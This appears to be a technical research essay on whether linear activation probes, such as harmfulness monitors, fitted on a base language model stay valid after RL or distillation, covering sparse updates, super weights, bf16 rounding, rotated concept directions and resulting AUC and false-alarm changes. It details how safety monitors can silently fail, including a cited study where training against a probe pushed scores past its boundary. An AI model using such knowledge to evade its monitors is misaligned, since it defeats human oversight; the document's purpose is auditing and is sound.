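The limit's usefulness depends on *μ*. With *K* at 0.0001, the limit is 0.014 if *μ* is 1, and 1.4 if *μ* is 0.0001. Zhu and colleagues don't calculate the limit because they consider it computationally prohibitive to measure curvature directly in large reasoning models. Their theory predicts that RL steers its updates into directions of low curvature, where *μ* is small and the limit is loose. Changes in those directions hardly affect the output probabilities, but they could still move activations inside the model. The limit also covers only one step, so the total change it allows grows over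 a run.

This limit implies others, by standard results on how matrices respond to small changes. No singular value of *W* can change by more than ‖*D*‖₂. The group of directions that *W* stretches most can rotate by an angle whose sine is at most ‖*D*‖₂/*γ*, where *γ* is the gap between the smallest singular value in the group and the next one below it. A change with norm 0.02 can turn the group by at most 3 degrees if the gap is 0.4, but by up to 30 degrees if the gap is 0.04. In the RL-trained models that Zhu and colleagues examined, the singular values and leading directions stayed nearly the same. But a concept direction need not be one of these leading directions of the weight matrices.

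### Sparsity depends on how the weights are written down

An attention head, the part of a transformer layer that moves information between tokens, reads from the residual stream through a value matrix and writes back through an output matrix. In between, it holds the information in a small internal space, which has 128 coordinates in Llama-3.1-8B. Nothing outside the head uses these coordinates. Zhu and colleagues multiply the value matrix by a rotation and the output matrix by a matching rotation that cancels the first. They prove that the attention block then gives exactly the same output for every input.

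Rotating every head in a model this way changes nearly all the weights in the value and output matrices, so the update sparsity there is close to zero. But the residual stream stays the same, apart from rounding errors, and every probe on it works as before. An auditor who judged by sparsity would discard these probes even though they still work.

The rotation also changes how sparse a real update looks. Suppose RL changes one weight in the value matrix by *d*. In rotated copies of the models before and after RL, the same change spreads over 128 weights, each of which moves by *d* times an entry of the rotation. The update can therefore change up to 128 times as many weights, even though each rotated model behaves exactly like its original. The spectral norm and rank of the update stay the same.

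Zhu and colleagues used the rotations to test why separate RL runs tend to change the same weights. They rotated the heads in layers 20 and 25 of Qwen3-4B-Base and also shuffled the order of the heads in layer 20. After training this model with RL, they compared the positions of the changed weights with those from a run on the original model. The overlap fell to chance level in the two altered layers but stayed high everywhere else. They take this as strong causal evidence that the pretrained model's structure steers RL updates. But some of the drop would occur even if both models had learned the same thing, because a position in a rotated matrix no longer corresponds to the same position in the original.

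Not every part of a transformer allows such rotations. The MLP, the feed-forward block in each layer, applies a nonlinear function to each internal coordinate separately, so mixing those coordinates would change its output. Reordering them would not, but reordering them the same way in both models leaves the number of changed weights the same. The argument therefore applies most directly to the attention matrices.

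### When one weight matters a great deal

The one-layer limit is the norm of the change times the length of the input, so a small change can have a large effect if it multiplies an unusually large input. In an extreme case, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024, *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*) set one weight of Llama-7B to zero, and the model's average accuracy on seven tests fell from 70.1% to 35.1%. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, rose from 5.7 to 1,211. Setting the 7,000 largest other weights to zero lowered the average accuracy by less than one percentage point.

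Yu and colleagues call such a weight a super weight. The one in Llama-7B sits in an early layer, in the matrix that writes the MLP's output to the residual stream. It multiplies an input coordinate that is already far larger than the rest, which produces a huge value in a single coordinate of the residual stream. Skip connections, which add each layer's input to its output, carry this value to all later layers. Zeroing the weight shrank the value by 75%. When Yu and colleagues restored the value but left the weight at zero, average accuracy recovered only to about 50%, so the weight must also act in other ways.

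It is unclear how common super weights are. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, zeroed the weights at published super weight positions in five models, and perplexity rose by orders of magnitude in each. They had no published positions for five other models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it, so they zeroed the weights of largest magnitude instead, with no measurable effect. Those models may have no super weights, or magnitude may be a poor way to find them.

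The effect of removing huge activations also varies between models. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that setting a few of them to zero sharply increased perplexity in LLaMA-2 models. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) found that doing so badly harmed some models, such as LLaMA-2-7B, but barely affected others, such as Falcon-2-11B, with no clear indicator of which models would be harmed. *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models* (Wang et al., 2025) traces activations with unusually large norms to inputs that line up with the direction a module stretches most. This result concerns the weights themselves, not a change to them, but it shows that real inputs can reach a matrix's worst case, so one should not assume they point in random directions.

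Setting a weight to zero is a much larger change than RL is likely to make. The smallest change that bf16 can record is under 1% of a weight, and when Yu and colleagues scaled super weights up moderately, accuracy rose slightly. Training experiments are closer to the auditor's situation. Subramanian and colleagues trained only 4,096 of OLMo-1B's 1.28 billion weights (less than 0.001%) on multiple-choice science questions. When they trained the 4,096 they ranked as super weights, accuracy fell from 60.7% to 26.3%, which is about chance. When they instead trained 4,096 random positions in the same type of matrix, accuracy rose to 64.2%.

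This experiment shows that two equally sparse updates can have opposite effects, even at extreme sparsity, but it does not predict the effects of RL. The training was supervised, used a learning rate about thirty times higher than is typical for RL, and changed more than a third of the super weights by over 10%. The random control was also run only once. Subramanian and colleagues attribute the collapse to changing isolated weights without coordinating the rest of the layer. They contrast this with a low-rank method by Morris and colleagues (2026), which succeeds with as few as 13 trainable parameters because each one affects the entire layer.

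### How a small shift can turn a concept direction

An auditor cares less about how far activations move than about what the movement does to the difference between the class means. Call that difference *c*. If training moves the mean harmful activation by *s₁* and the mean harmless one by *s₂*, the new difference is *c* + *s₁* − *s₂*. Any movement that the two classes share cancels. If the remaining part, *s₁* − *s₂*, is perpendicular to *c*, the concept direction turns by an angle *θ* with

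tan *θ* = ‖*s₁* − *s₂*‖ / ‖*c*‖.

This formula does not depend on the length of the activations, so the cosine between old and new activations can be misleading. Suppose the class means differ by 5% of the length of a typical activation. Shifting the harmful class by 2.9% of that length, perpendicular to both *c* and the activations, turns the concept direction by 30 degrees, but each harmful activation still has a cosine of 0.9996 with its old value. The table gives the angle for other combinations of class difference and shift, both as percentages of the activation's length.

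| Shift of one class | Cosine of that class with its old activations | Turn if the gap is 2% | Turn if the gap is 5% | Turn if the gap is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99995 | 27° | 11° | 3° |
| 2.9% | 0.9996 | 55° | 30° | 8° |
| 5% | 0.9988 | 68° | 45° | 14° |

Activations can also move a lot without turning the concept direction. If both classes shift together by 50% of the activation's length, at right angles to the activations, the cosine between the old and new activations falls to 0.89, but the concept direction stays the same. The cosine therefore doesn't show whether the direction is intact, since it can also stay close to 1 when the direction has turned by 30 degrees.

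The example assumes that all harmful prompts shift in the same direction. If each shifted by 2.9% in its own random direction, the shifts would mostly average out. Over 200 prompts, the mean would move by about 0.2%, and the direction would turn by only 2 degrees. The example also assumes that training moves one class and not the other, which is harder than it may seem. A purely linear layer applies *D* to both means, so their shifts differ by *D·c*, and means that are close together have similar shifts. Suppose a layer adds *D·x* to the residual stream and otherwise passes *c* through unchanged. To turn *c* by 30 degrees with a perpendicular shift, *D* would need a spectral norm of at least 0.58. The norms from the 90% sparsity example, 0.0025 to 0.49, allow perpendicular shifts to turn *c* by at most 0.14 to 26 degrees.

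This is the best argument for reuse based on the mathematics of a single layer, and it depends on the size of *D*, not its sparsity. It is weaker for real transformers because their layers are not linear. If an MLP unit is active for harmful prompts and inactive for harmless ones, changing its outgoing weights moves only the harmful class. Attention also brings in information from other tokens, and two prompts whose activations differ by 5% at the last token may differ much more at the word that makes one of them harmful.

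### From one layer to thirty-two

Errors from all the layers add to the same running sum. Mukherjee and colleagues found that RL updates nearly all layers with similar sparsity, so we can't assume that most layers add no error. If each layer multiplies the existing error by a factor *g* and adds a new error of 1%, an error of *e* after one layer becomes at most *g·e* + 1% after the next, where errors are measured as a share of the activation's length.

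If every new error points in the same direction as the old one and *g* is 1.01, the errors compound to 1.01³² − 1, or about 37%, after 32 layers. If the errors are independent and each layer preserves the length of the error it inherits, the total is √32 × 1%, or about 6%. Independence is plausible for unrelated changes, because two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are almost perpendicular. It is less plausible if the layers were trained together towards the same goal, since RL may push several of them to move activations in the same direction.

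Neither figure is a limit, because both assume that *g* is close to 1. If each layer amplifies inherited errors by 10% and the errors line up, the total reaches about 200%. If each layer instead shrinks inherited errors by 10%, the total stays below 10%. Yu and colleagues found that the huge value produced by the super weight in Llama-7B keeps exactly the same size from layer 2 onwards, so skip connections can carry a disturbance forward without shrinking it. But that value is in one coordinate and is the same for every prompt, so an ordinary error could behave differently.

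The effect on the concept direction depends on how much of the accumulated error differs between the classes. If the gap between the class means is 5%, a 6% error that affects only one class and is perpendicular to the gap turns the direction by nearly 50 degrees, and a 37% error turns it by about 82 degrees. If both classes share the error, the direction doesn't turn, however large the error is.

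If changes accumulate across layers, activations should drift further with depth. This fits the finding by Du and colleagues that drift after RL was concentrated in late layers. The same pattern would also arise if RL changed the late layers more. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the changed weights were spread evenly across layers, which gives that explanation little support but doesn't rule it out, because equally sparse updates can differ widely in size.

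## Does it matter where the changed weights sit?

The location of the changed weights matters because a probe reads the residual stream at one layer, and changes in later layers can't affect that reading. If RL changed only the last few layers of a model, a probe in the middle would keep working however large the changes were. Measurements of RL-trained models show that the changes are not limited to the last few layers.

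### Even across layers, banded inside matrices

Mukherjee and colleagues computed update sparsity separately for each layer and each type of matrix in two models, one trained with DPO and one with PRIME. Sparsity was similar across layers and across the matrices within each layer, except in layer normalisation, a rescaling step before each block, whose weights almost never changed. In Llama-3.1-8B, the MLP holds about 176 million of each layer's 218 million weights, so if sparsity were equal, about four in five changed weights would be in MLPs.

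For the five RL successors whose overlap they measured, Zhu and colleagues mapped how many of the runs had changed each position in the 13th layer's matrices. The changes form bands, which are rows in the query, key and value matrices and columns in the attention output matrix. Most of the runs changed the positions in these bands, even though their data and algorithms differed. In a separate run, the bands were already visible at step 240 and kept their shape until step 1,200 while the number of changed weights grew. Successors of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Small-24B have similar bands.

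Both findings can be true, because every matrix can have the same share of changed weights and still have them clustered in certain rows. Mukherjee and colleagues also found that the changed positions overlap between training runs. When they ran DPO twice from the same model with different random seeds, the second run changed 60.5% of the positions that the first changed, against 36.7% expected by chance. PRIME changed 59.1% of the positions that a DPO run from the same starting model changed, against 23.0% by chance. Where RL will change a given model is therefore partly predictable, but this doesn't show what the changes do to a concept.

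### What attention and MLP changes can do

At each position, an attention head compares a query vector with the key vectors from that position and every earlier one. The head uses the resulting attention weights to compute a weighted average of the value vectors from those positions, and its output matrix maps that average into the residual stream. Changes to the query and key matrices therefore alter which earlier tokens influence a position, while changes to the value and output matrices alter what the head takes from those tokens and the direction in which it writes.

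The location of the changed weights matters for a probe on the final token of a prompt. If every prompt ends in a question mark, that token is the same for harmful and harmless prompts, so all the information that separates them has to reach it through attention. Suppose one head contributes a gap of length 1 between the class means, and the rest of the model contributes another gap of length 1 at right angles to it. If RL redirects some of that head's attention and shrinks its contribution by 20%, the concept direction turns by about 6 degrees.

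The bands may have a more specific effect. Zhu and colleagues mark the boundaries between heads along the rows of the query matrix and the columns of the output matrix, so each band corresponds to a coordinate inside a head. Changing a column of the output matrix changes the direction in which that coordinate writes. If the coordinate is higher on average for harmful prompts, the concept direction gains a component along the change.

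The MLP processes each position separately. Each of its units has incoming weights, which determine when it is active, and outgoing weights, which determine the direction of its output. Changing only the incoming weights can rotate a concept direction. For example, take a unit whose outgoing vector has length 1 and which is inactive on both harmful and harmless prompts. If the change makes it activate at 0.5 on harmful prompts only, the difference between the mean activations for the two classes shifts by 0.5 along that vector.

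### Layer-norm gains

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula for RMSNorm, the type of layer normalisation that Llama models use:

RMSNorm(*x*) = *γ* ⊙ *x* / RMS(*x*)

RMS(*x*) is the square root of the average squared entry of *x*, ⊙ means multiplying coordinate by coordinate, and *γ* holds one learned gain per coordinate. Llama-3.1-8B has two norms in each of its 32 layers and one more before the output. These 65 norms have 4,096 gains each, for a total of 266,240, or about 0.003% of the model's 8 billion weights. If RL changed every gain in an update that was otherwise 80% sparse, sparsity would fall to about 79.997%.

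In Llama-3.1-8B, raising one gain in the norm before an attention block by 1% has the same effect as raising 6,144 weights by 1%. These are all the weights in the query, key and value matrices that multiply that gain's coordinate. Changing all 4,096 gains in that norm is equivalent to rescaling about 25 million weights.

Changes to the norm gains affect a concept direction less than this suggests. If every gain rises by the same percentage, the direction the block receives doesn't turn. If each gain changes by a random amount of about 1%, it turns by about 0.6 degrees. The residual stream also bypasses the norm, so gain changes affect the stream only through what the block writes to it. Gains would have to change unevenly, by several per cent, to turn a concept direction much in a single step, although small effects from 65 norms could accumulate.

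Mukherjee and colleagues found almost no changes to these weights, and rounding could be the reason. The gains usually start pretraining at 1, so they may still be much larger than ordinary weights, and larger weights need larger changes to alter their bf16 values. A gain of 0.3 has to move by about 0.001 to round to the next bf16 value, which takes about 330 steps of 0.000003 in the same direction. A gain of 1.2 would need about 1,300 steps. Many RL runs are shorter than that, so RL could update the gains throughout a run without changing their bf16 values. This is a hypothesis based on assumed gain sizes. Comparing the 32-bit master copies of the gains before and after a run would test it.

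If the trainer keeps no 32-bit copy of the weights, the gains may not be able to change at all. *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (2026), a paper on models that control robots, calculates that without that copy, an update of 0.00001 can't change any weight larger than about 0.004.

Rounding to bf16 erases any hidden changes to the gains and the other weights, but the released model may then differ from the master copy in ways that matter. *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (2026) compared the probabilities that the two copies assign to the same tokens on maths problems. With ordinary rounding, the average difference in log-probability grew to between 0.10 and 0.45, so a typical token's probability differed by a factor of about 1.1 to 1.6. These figures reflect all the weights, not only the gains, but they suggest that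 a probe check on the bf16 release may not hold for a 32-bit version of the same model.

### The case that RL leaves the main structure alone

The best weight-based argument that concepts stay stable comes from Zhu and colleagues' Three-Gate Theory. In this theory, a KL limit first bounds each RL step, the step is then steered into directions of low curvature, and bf16 rounding finally hides the small changes that remain. On this account, sparsity is a by-product, and the location of the updates is the feature worth studying.

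The directions that a weight matrix stretches most, its leading singular directions, account for much of what it does. Zhu and colleagues rebuilt each matrix from these directions alone and called the largest entries in the rebuilt version "principal weights". They use these weights as a stand-in for sensitive directions, citing earlier experiments in which changing them damaged reasoning. RL changed principal weights less often than chance would predict.

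The leading directions and the stretch factors (the spectrum) also stayed nearly the same under RL, but SFT changed both much more. Zhu and colleagues found the same stability in models trained as agents, for example to search the web, and in models trained on human preferences.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometry of On-Policy Distillation*, repeated these measurements on Qwen3-8B and added a third method, on-policy distillation. The model writes its own answers, as in RL, but a stronger teacher model guides it on every token. The table gives their main results. Rotation is the angle between the leading subspaces before and after training in one representative layer, and spectral drift is the relative change in the stretch factors.

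| | SFT | On-policy distillation | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training steps | about 5,400 | 299 | 1,023 |
| Learning rate | 0.00001, falling to 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |
| Weights unchanged in bf16 | 8.1% | 51.6% | 77.2% |
| Rotation | above 10° | about 1° | below 0.5° |
| Spectral drift | around 0.001 | around 0.0001 | around 0.00001 |
| Changed weights that were among the smallest 30% | 31.9% | 53.6% | 73.5% |

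The SFT column is not a fair comparison because the SFT run started from the pretrained model, while the other two started from the model it produced. The SFT run also had a higher learning rate and took many more steps. Some of the twentyfold difference in rotation between SFT and RL must come from those settings.

Distillation and RL are easier to compare because they shared a starting model, maths prompts and a learning rate, and both trained on answers the model had written itself. Distillation still changed about twice as many weights in fewer than a third as many steps. So knowing that a model trained on its own answers at a low learning rate isn't enough to predict how sparse the update will be. The teacher's denser feedback is one likely cause of the difference, but the distillation run also used smaller batches, which make updates noisier. An auditor shouldn't treat a distilled successor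 as if it had gone through RL just because it trained on its own answers.

The last row of the table shows a weakness in the evidence from principal weights. If RL changed about 28% of the weights, as Shen and colleagues report for this comparison, and 73.5% of those were among the smallest 30%, then RL changed about 68% of the small weights and about 11% of the others. Rounding alone would produce a difference of this kind. Principal weights tend to be large, so RL might seem to avoid them even if its updates before rounding were the same size for all weights.

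The same objection applies to one of Zhu and colleagues' experiments. They ran RL on the 1.5-billion-weight model while allowing only half of the weights to change. After 320 steps, the average score on four maths tests was 53.8% when they trained the principal half, 55.4% when they trained the other half and 57.4% when they trained everything. They conclude that the useful changes from RL are outside the principal weights. But the principal weights also need larger updates before their stored bf16 values change, and the two halves' scores differ by less than two points.

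The rotation and drift measurements are better evidence than the locations of the changed entries, because they describe what the stored matrices do. Given these measurements, RL is unlikely to heavily reorganise a matrix's main directions.

### Must concept directions lie in the protected part?

The gap between two class means at some layer need not lie along the directions that the weight matrices stretch most. It is the sum of the gaps that the token embeddings and every earlier block contributed. Each block's contribution depends on how strongly its output matrix stretches a direction and on how much the classes differ along that direction inside the block. A large difference along a weakly stretched direction can therefore contribute more than a tiny difference along a strongly stretched one.

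In an invented example, an output matrix stretches one direction by a factor of 10 and two others by 0.5. The classes differ by 0.02 along the first direction and by 1 along the second, so the matrix writes a gap of 0.2 along its leading direction and 0.5 along a weak one. RL then rotates the outputs of the two weak directions by 30 degrees within their shared plane. The leading direction and the stretch factors don't change, so both of Zhu and colleagues' measures would be zero, but the concept direction this matrix writes turns by 28 degrees.

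Real RL updates may not do this, but there is evidence that directions can move while the spectrum is preserved. *ISO* (2026) also finds that RL leaves the spectra of weight matrices nearly unchanged, and argues that the model acquires new behaviour through changes in the input and output directions paired with the singular values. This is compatible with small rotations of the leading subspace, because the rotation measure compares whole subspaces (512 directions at a time in Shen and colleagues' analysis). It doesn't detect directions turning within the subspace or changes outside it.

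A random direction in a 4,096-dimensional residual stream has about an eighth of its squared length inside a given 512-dimensional subspace. A real concept direction probably has more than that inside the leading subspace of a matrix that helped write it, because the matrix amplifies directions in that subspace. But subtracting one class mean from the other removes what the classes share, and the strongest directions may carry mostly shared content. Zhu and colleagues did not measure any concept directions, so their results don't settle how much of a concept direction lies in the part RL leaves alone.

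RL's effect also seems to be more concentrated than the even spread of changed weights would suggest. Shen and colleagues found that the stable rank of the total RL update fell during training, so that a few directions came to dominate it. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) found that one singular value of the update was much larger than the next, and traces most of the improvement in reasoning to that direction, even though it doesn't account for most of the update's total size. In models that reason about images, *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026) found that the concentration was strongest in the middle-to-late layers. A concentrated update turns a concept direction only if the two classes differ along the input direction the update responds to, and the number of changed weights in each layer doesn't show whether they do.

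### Training a single layer

Location clearly matters for what RL achieves. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Is One Layer Enough?*, ran RL on one layer at a time and froze the rest of the model. They define a layer's contribution as

*C*(*k*) = (*S*ₖ − *S*_base) / (*S*_full − *S*_base)

where *S*ₖ is the test score after training only layer *k*, *S*_base is the score before RL and *S*_full is the score after RL on all the weights. In Qwen3-1.7B-Base, full training raised the average maths score from 44.1% to 50.8%, and training only layer 10 raised it to 51.8%, a contribution of 114%. Layer 24 alone recovered 28%. Training only the first layer of Qwen3-8B-Base lowered the score from 58.0% to 53.7%.

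Zhang and colleagues tested seven models, including two that they trained on household tasks in a text-based simulation. In all seven, training only the best layer worked at least as well as training the whole model, and the best layers were mostly near the middle. The improvements over full training are small, and picking the best of 28 layers favours lucky results. This is better evidence that training one layer can recover most of the gain from full training than that it can beat full training.

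Full training spread its changes across all layers instead of concentrating them in these useful ones. In Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the size of the weight change (the square root of the sum of squared changes) was between about 0.5 and 0.8 in every layer. The size of a layer's change therefore doesn't show how much that layer could contribute to what the model learns. Equal changes in two layers could also affect a concept direction very differently, but Zhang and colleagues measured only test scores.

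### The one firm guarantee

If single-layer training leaves the token embeddings and all layers before layer *k* unchanged, the base model and its successor have identical activations entering layer *k* for the same tokens. This is because each earlier layer receives the same input and applies the same weights in both models. Sparsity alone doesn't guarantee this. A probe that reads activations anywhere up to that point gives the same score for both models, so its AUC, offset and alarm threshold all carry over.

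If RL changes only layer 10 of Qwen3-1.7B-Base, for example, the outputs of layers 0 to 9 stay exactly the same for a given input. The outputs of layer 10 and later layers may change, even though the later layers keep the same weights, because their input can change. A steering vector added before layer 10 may also affect the model differently, because its effect passes through the changed layer.

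The condition that both models process the same tokens may not hold. If the developer changes the standard text that surrounds each user message, the successor's activations will differ at every layer. The successor may also write different answers, so a monitor applied to generated text will receive activations the base model never produced, although running both models on the same answer would still give identical values. Different software or hardware can also add tiny numerical differences.

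Evenly spread sparse updates don't meet the main condition. At 95% sparsity, about 11 million of the 218 million weights in the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B would change, so the guarantee would not hold from that layer on. Du and colleagues found smaller drift in early layers, but this is only a tendency and needs to be measured in each model.

Developers could guarantee that probes on early layers keep working by freezing those layers and the embeddings. Zhang and colleagues trained only the middle five layers of Qwen3-8B-Base, layers 15 to 19, and the model averaged 68.2% on maths, compared with 66.4% after full training. Every probe on the outputs of the first 15 layers would work exactly as before on the partly trained model. An auditor could confirm this without running either model, by comparing the two weight files layer by layer from the embeddings up to the first difference.

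## How can a concept direction move while a probe keeps working?

When RL has changed layers before the one a probe reads, the successor's activations will usually differ from the base model's, but the probe's scores may stay the same. The score *w·h + b* depends on the activation *h* only through its component along *w*, so adding a vector of any length perpendicular to *w* leaves the score unchanged. In Llama-3.1-8B, 4,095 of the 4,096 dimensions are perpendicular to any given *w*. A shift in a random direction typically has only 1/64 of its length along *w*, so a shift half as long as the activation would typically change that component by less than 1% of the activation's length.

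In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) define the "probe-invisible subspace" as the set of activation changes that leave every probe's score unchanged. If the rows of a matrix *W* are the probes' weight vectors, this subspace contains every vector *v* with *Wv* = 0. Eleven linearly independent probes on activations with 3,584 coordinates leave 3,573 invisible dimensions. Treating activations as the same when they differ only by an invisible vector gives the "probe-visible quotient", which for a single probe is one number per prompt, equivalent to its score. Lee and Kondor prove that if the probes of two models compute the same family of concepts, their quotients match, even if the full activation spaces do not. An old probe can therefore keep working after RL if its score for each prompt stays roughly the same. Keeping the same AUC requires even less, because AUC depends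 only on the order of the scores.

### A shift shared by both classes

Suppose a probe's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, centered at −1.04 for harmless prompts and +1.04 for harmful ones. With the threshold at zero, the probe catches 85% of harmful prompts and flags 15% of harmless ones, and its AUC is 0.93. If RL then adds the same vector to every activation, raising every score by 1, the AUC and the concept direction stay the same, but the probe now flags 48% of harmless prompts.

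Tsatsos found changes that look like this. At their default threshold, the four base-model probes flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that merely sound harmful. The same probes flagged 38% to 68% when applied unchanged to distilled successors, although their AUC on the same test set changed by at most 0.042. Wider score distributions alone are unlikely to explain the top of that range, because widening a symmetric distribution around its average can't push more than half of the prompts over the threshold. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), training a model against a fixed probe moved the scores of both classes past the probe's boundary, but the classes remained separable.

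If the shift is the same for both classes, an auditor can correct it without labels by running the same prompts through both models and subtracting the average change in score from the offset *b*. If the classes moved by different amounts, this correction puts the threshold in the wrong place, and the auditor needs labelled prompts to detect the error.

### From an angle to an AUC

Rotation changes the difference between the class means instead of moving both means together. Tsatsos derives how much accuracy a rotation should cost under simple assumptions. Let *d′* be the distance between the average scores of the two classes, divided by their common standard deviation *σ*. In the example above, *d′* is about 2.09. Now pick one harmful and one harmless prompt at random and subtract the harmless score from the harmful one. The result follows a bell curve with mean *d′σ* and standard deviation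 *σ*√2, since the variances of the two scores add. The AUC is the probability that this difference is positive, so

AUC = Φ(*d′*/√2)

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*.

Next, picture the activations of the two classes as round Gaussian clouds of equal size, with the same standard deviation in every direction. The best probe points along the line between the centres. A probe at an angle *θ* to that line measures a distance between the centres that is smaller by a factor of cos *θ*, but the clouds are just as wide along its direction, because they are round. Therefore

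*d′*(transferred) = *d′*(own) · cos *θ*.

Suppose the successor's own probe has an AUC of 0.93 and its concept direction has turned by 30 degrees. Since Φ(1.476) = 0.93, *d′* for the successor's own probe is 1.476 × √2 = 2.087. For the transferred probe, *d′* is 2.087 × cos 30° = 1.807, so its AUC is Φ(1.807/√2) = Φ(1.278) = 0.899, about 0.03 lower. A turn of 45 degrees would lower the AUC to 0.85, and one of 60 degrees to 0.77.

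The drop of 0.03 understates the loss for a monitor that must raise few false alarms. If the auditor resets the threshold so that each probe flags only 1% of harmless prompts, the model's own probe catches 41% of harmful prompts and the transferred probe catches 30%.

The cosine rule compares the old probe with the successor's own probe, not with the old probe's performance on the base model. A 30-degree rotation can therefore leave the old probe working exactly as well as before. This happens if RL adds a new class difference at right angles to the old one, as in the earlier example where one class shifted sideways. The difference along *w* stays the same, and the successor's own probe does better because it can also use the addition. If RL instead rotates the class difference without changing its length, the old probe loses 13% of its class separation. In both cases the old probe has 87%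 of the separation of the successor's own probe.

The next table shows the effects of several changes, made one at a time to the same pair of round clouds. The direction cosine is the cosine between the class differences before and after RL.

| Change | Direction cosine | Own probe's AUC | Transferred probe's AUC | Harmless prompts flagged at the old threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 15% |
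| Both clouds shift by one standard deviation along *w* | 1 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 48% |
| The class difference swings by 30° around its midpoint | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 18% |
| A new perpendicular difference turns it by 30° | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 15% |
| Both clouds become 15% wider in every direction | 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 18% |

In the last row, the spread of the classes changes but their means don't, so the direction cosine is 1. The old probe still loses as much performance as it does when the class difference rotates by 30 degrees. Refitting doesn't help, because the classes overlap more in every direction.

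Real activations don't form round clouds, so the rule is only a reference point. In Tsatsos's study, a probe trained on the distilled successor of Llama-3.1-8B had an AUC of 0.930, and the concept direction had turned by 35 degrees. The rule predicts an AUC of 0.89 for the transferred probe, and the measured value was 0.897. In all four distilled models, the transferred probe kept more separation than the angle predicted, which would happen if part of the rotation was perpendicular to *w*. Tsatsos calls this pattern exploratory because it rests on four models.

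### Concepts without a gap

The rule also assumes that the two classes form separate clusters. Some concepts are matters of degree, and the label marks which side of a threshold an input falls on. Inputs close to the threshold are then common, and a small rotation puts many of them on the wrong side.

In an experiment on artificial data, Lee and Kondor placed the same eight hidden variables in two simulated activation spaces and fitted five probes in the first. They then transferred a further concept using only the directions those probes responded to, and rotated that concept step by step away from those directions. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, fell from 0.993 with no rotation to 0.827 at 30 degrees, 0.668 at 60 degrees and 0.508 at 90 degrees. For two clouds separated well enough to give 0.993, the cosine rule would predict about 0.98 at 30 degrees.

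Lee and Kondor say that accuracy falls as cos²*θ*, but their figures are closer to 1 − *θ*/180°. In a single round cloud of points, that is the fraction whose projections onto two directions *θ* apart have the same sign. This suggests that the label splits one cloud of activations through the middle. The rotation preserved the information, since a map fitted on the full activations kept accuracy above 0.98 at every angle.

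Rotating a concept direction by a given angle will therefore probably degrade a probe for a graded concept, such as the model's confidence, more than a probe for two clearly distinct kinds of prompt.

### Decodability and direction stability

A probe fitted to the trained model's own activations can reach perfect AUC even if the old concept direction has moved. Its AUC measures only whether the concept can be decoded, whereas a stable direction requires the same vector to separate the classes before and after training. In Nabi's GRPO comparison, decodability was perfect but the cosine between the old and new directions was low.

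Two fitted probes can have a low cosine even if the concept has not moved. When classes are far apart, many directions separate them almost perfectly. For example, if two classes form round clouds with a *d′* of 8, a probe at 45 degrees to the line between their centres still has a *d′* of 5.7 and an AUC of 0.99997. Two such probes tilted to opposite sides of that line have a cosine of 0, yet both classify the same concept in the same model almost perfectly.

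Something similar but less extreme happens in real activations. In Nabi's base model, the cosine between the difference of the class means and a fitted probe's weight vector fell to about 0.73 near layer 15, an angle of 43 degrees, although both directions had an AUC at or near 1. Nabi's two classes, maths problems and trivia questions, also differ in vocabulary and subject, and a classifier that used only word frequencies reached an AUC of 0.991. When classes differ in so many ways, many directions can separate them, and a fitted probe could use any of these.

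Which separating direction a probe finds depends partly on how it is trained. Regularisation, which shrinks a probe's weights to prevent overfitting, favours some directions over others. If the classes are perfectly separable and regularisation is weak, a few prompts near the boundary can determine the direction. The activations alone determine the difference of the class means, so it is the better vector for testing whether the class difference moved. The transferred probe's AUC shows whether the old probe still works.

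A probe's weight vector can also turn when the difference between the class means stays the same. Suppose the means differ by 1 in each of two uncorrelated coordinates, and both coordinates have a standard deviation of 1 within each class. The best probe weights them equally, because the optimal weight on each coordinate is the difference between the means divided by the variance. If RL doubles the standard deviation of the second coordinate without moving either mean, the best weight on it falls to a quarter of the weight on the first, and the probe's direction turns by 31 degrees.

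Lee and Kondor found that the overlap between probe weight vectors only partly predicts whether a concept is readable. They fitted 13 probes for safety and sentiment concepts on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, removed one at a time, and measured how much of its weight vector lay in the span of the other twelve. They then transferred the removed concept to other models through that span. For jailbreaking, only 16% of the vector's squared length was in the span, but the transferred probe reached an AUC of about 0.93 in all three target models, because jailbreak prompts also register on the probes for toxicity and harmful content. For privacy violations, 21% was in the span, but the AUC was below 0.5. Across 18 concepts, the overlap still correlated with the transferred AUC, with a correlation between 0.74 and 0.80.

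### Comparing directions in the same coordinates

A cosine is only meaningful if both vectors use the same units, and activation coordinates differ greatly in scale. In an invented example, the first coordinate has a standard deviation of 100 and the next two have a standard deviation of 1. The class difference is (10, 1, 0) in the base model and (10, 0, 1) in the successor. The raw cosine is 0.99, so the direction looks nearly unchanged. But the gap of 10 in the first coordinate is only a tenth of that coordinate's standard deviation, so it hardly separates the classes. Dividing every coordinate by its standard deviation gives (0.1, 1, 0) and (0.1, 0, 1), whose cosine is 0.01.

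Tsatsos found raw cosines unreliable in practice. The raw cosine between the harmfulness directions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and its distilled successor ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on which prompts were held out. Dividing both models' activations by the base model's standard deviations gave a steady cosine of about 0.82.

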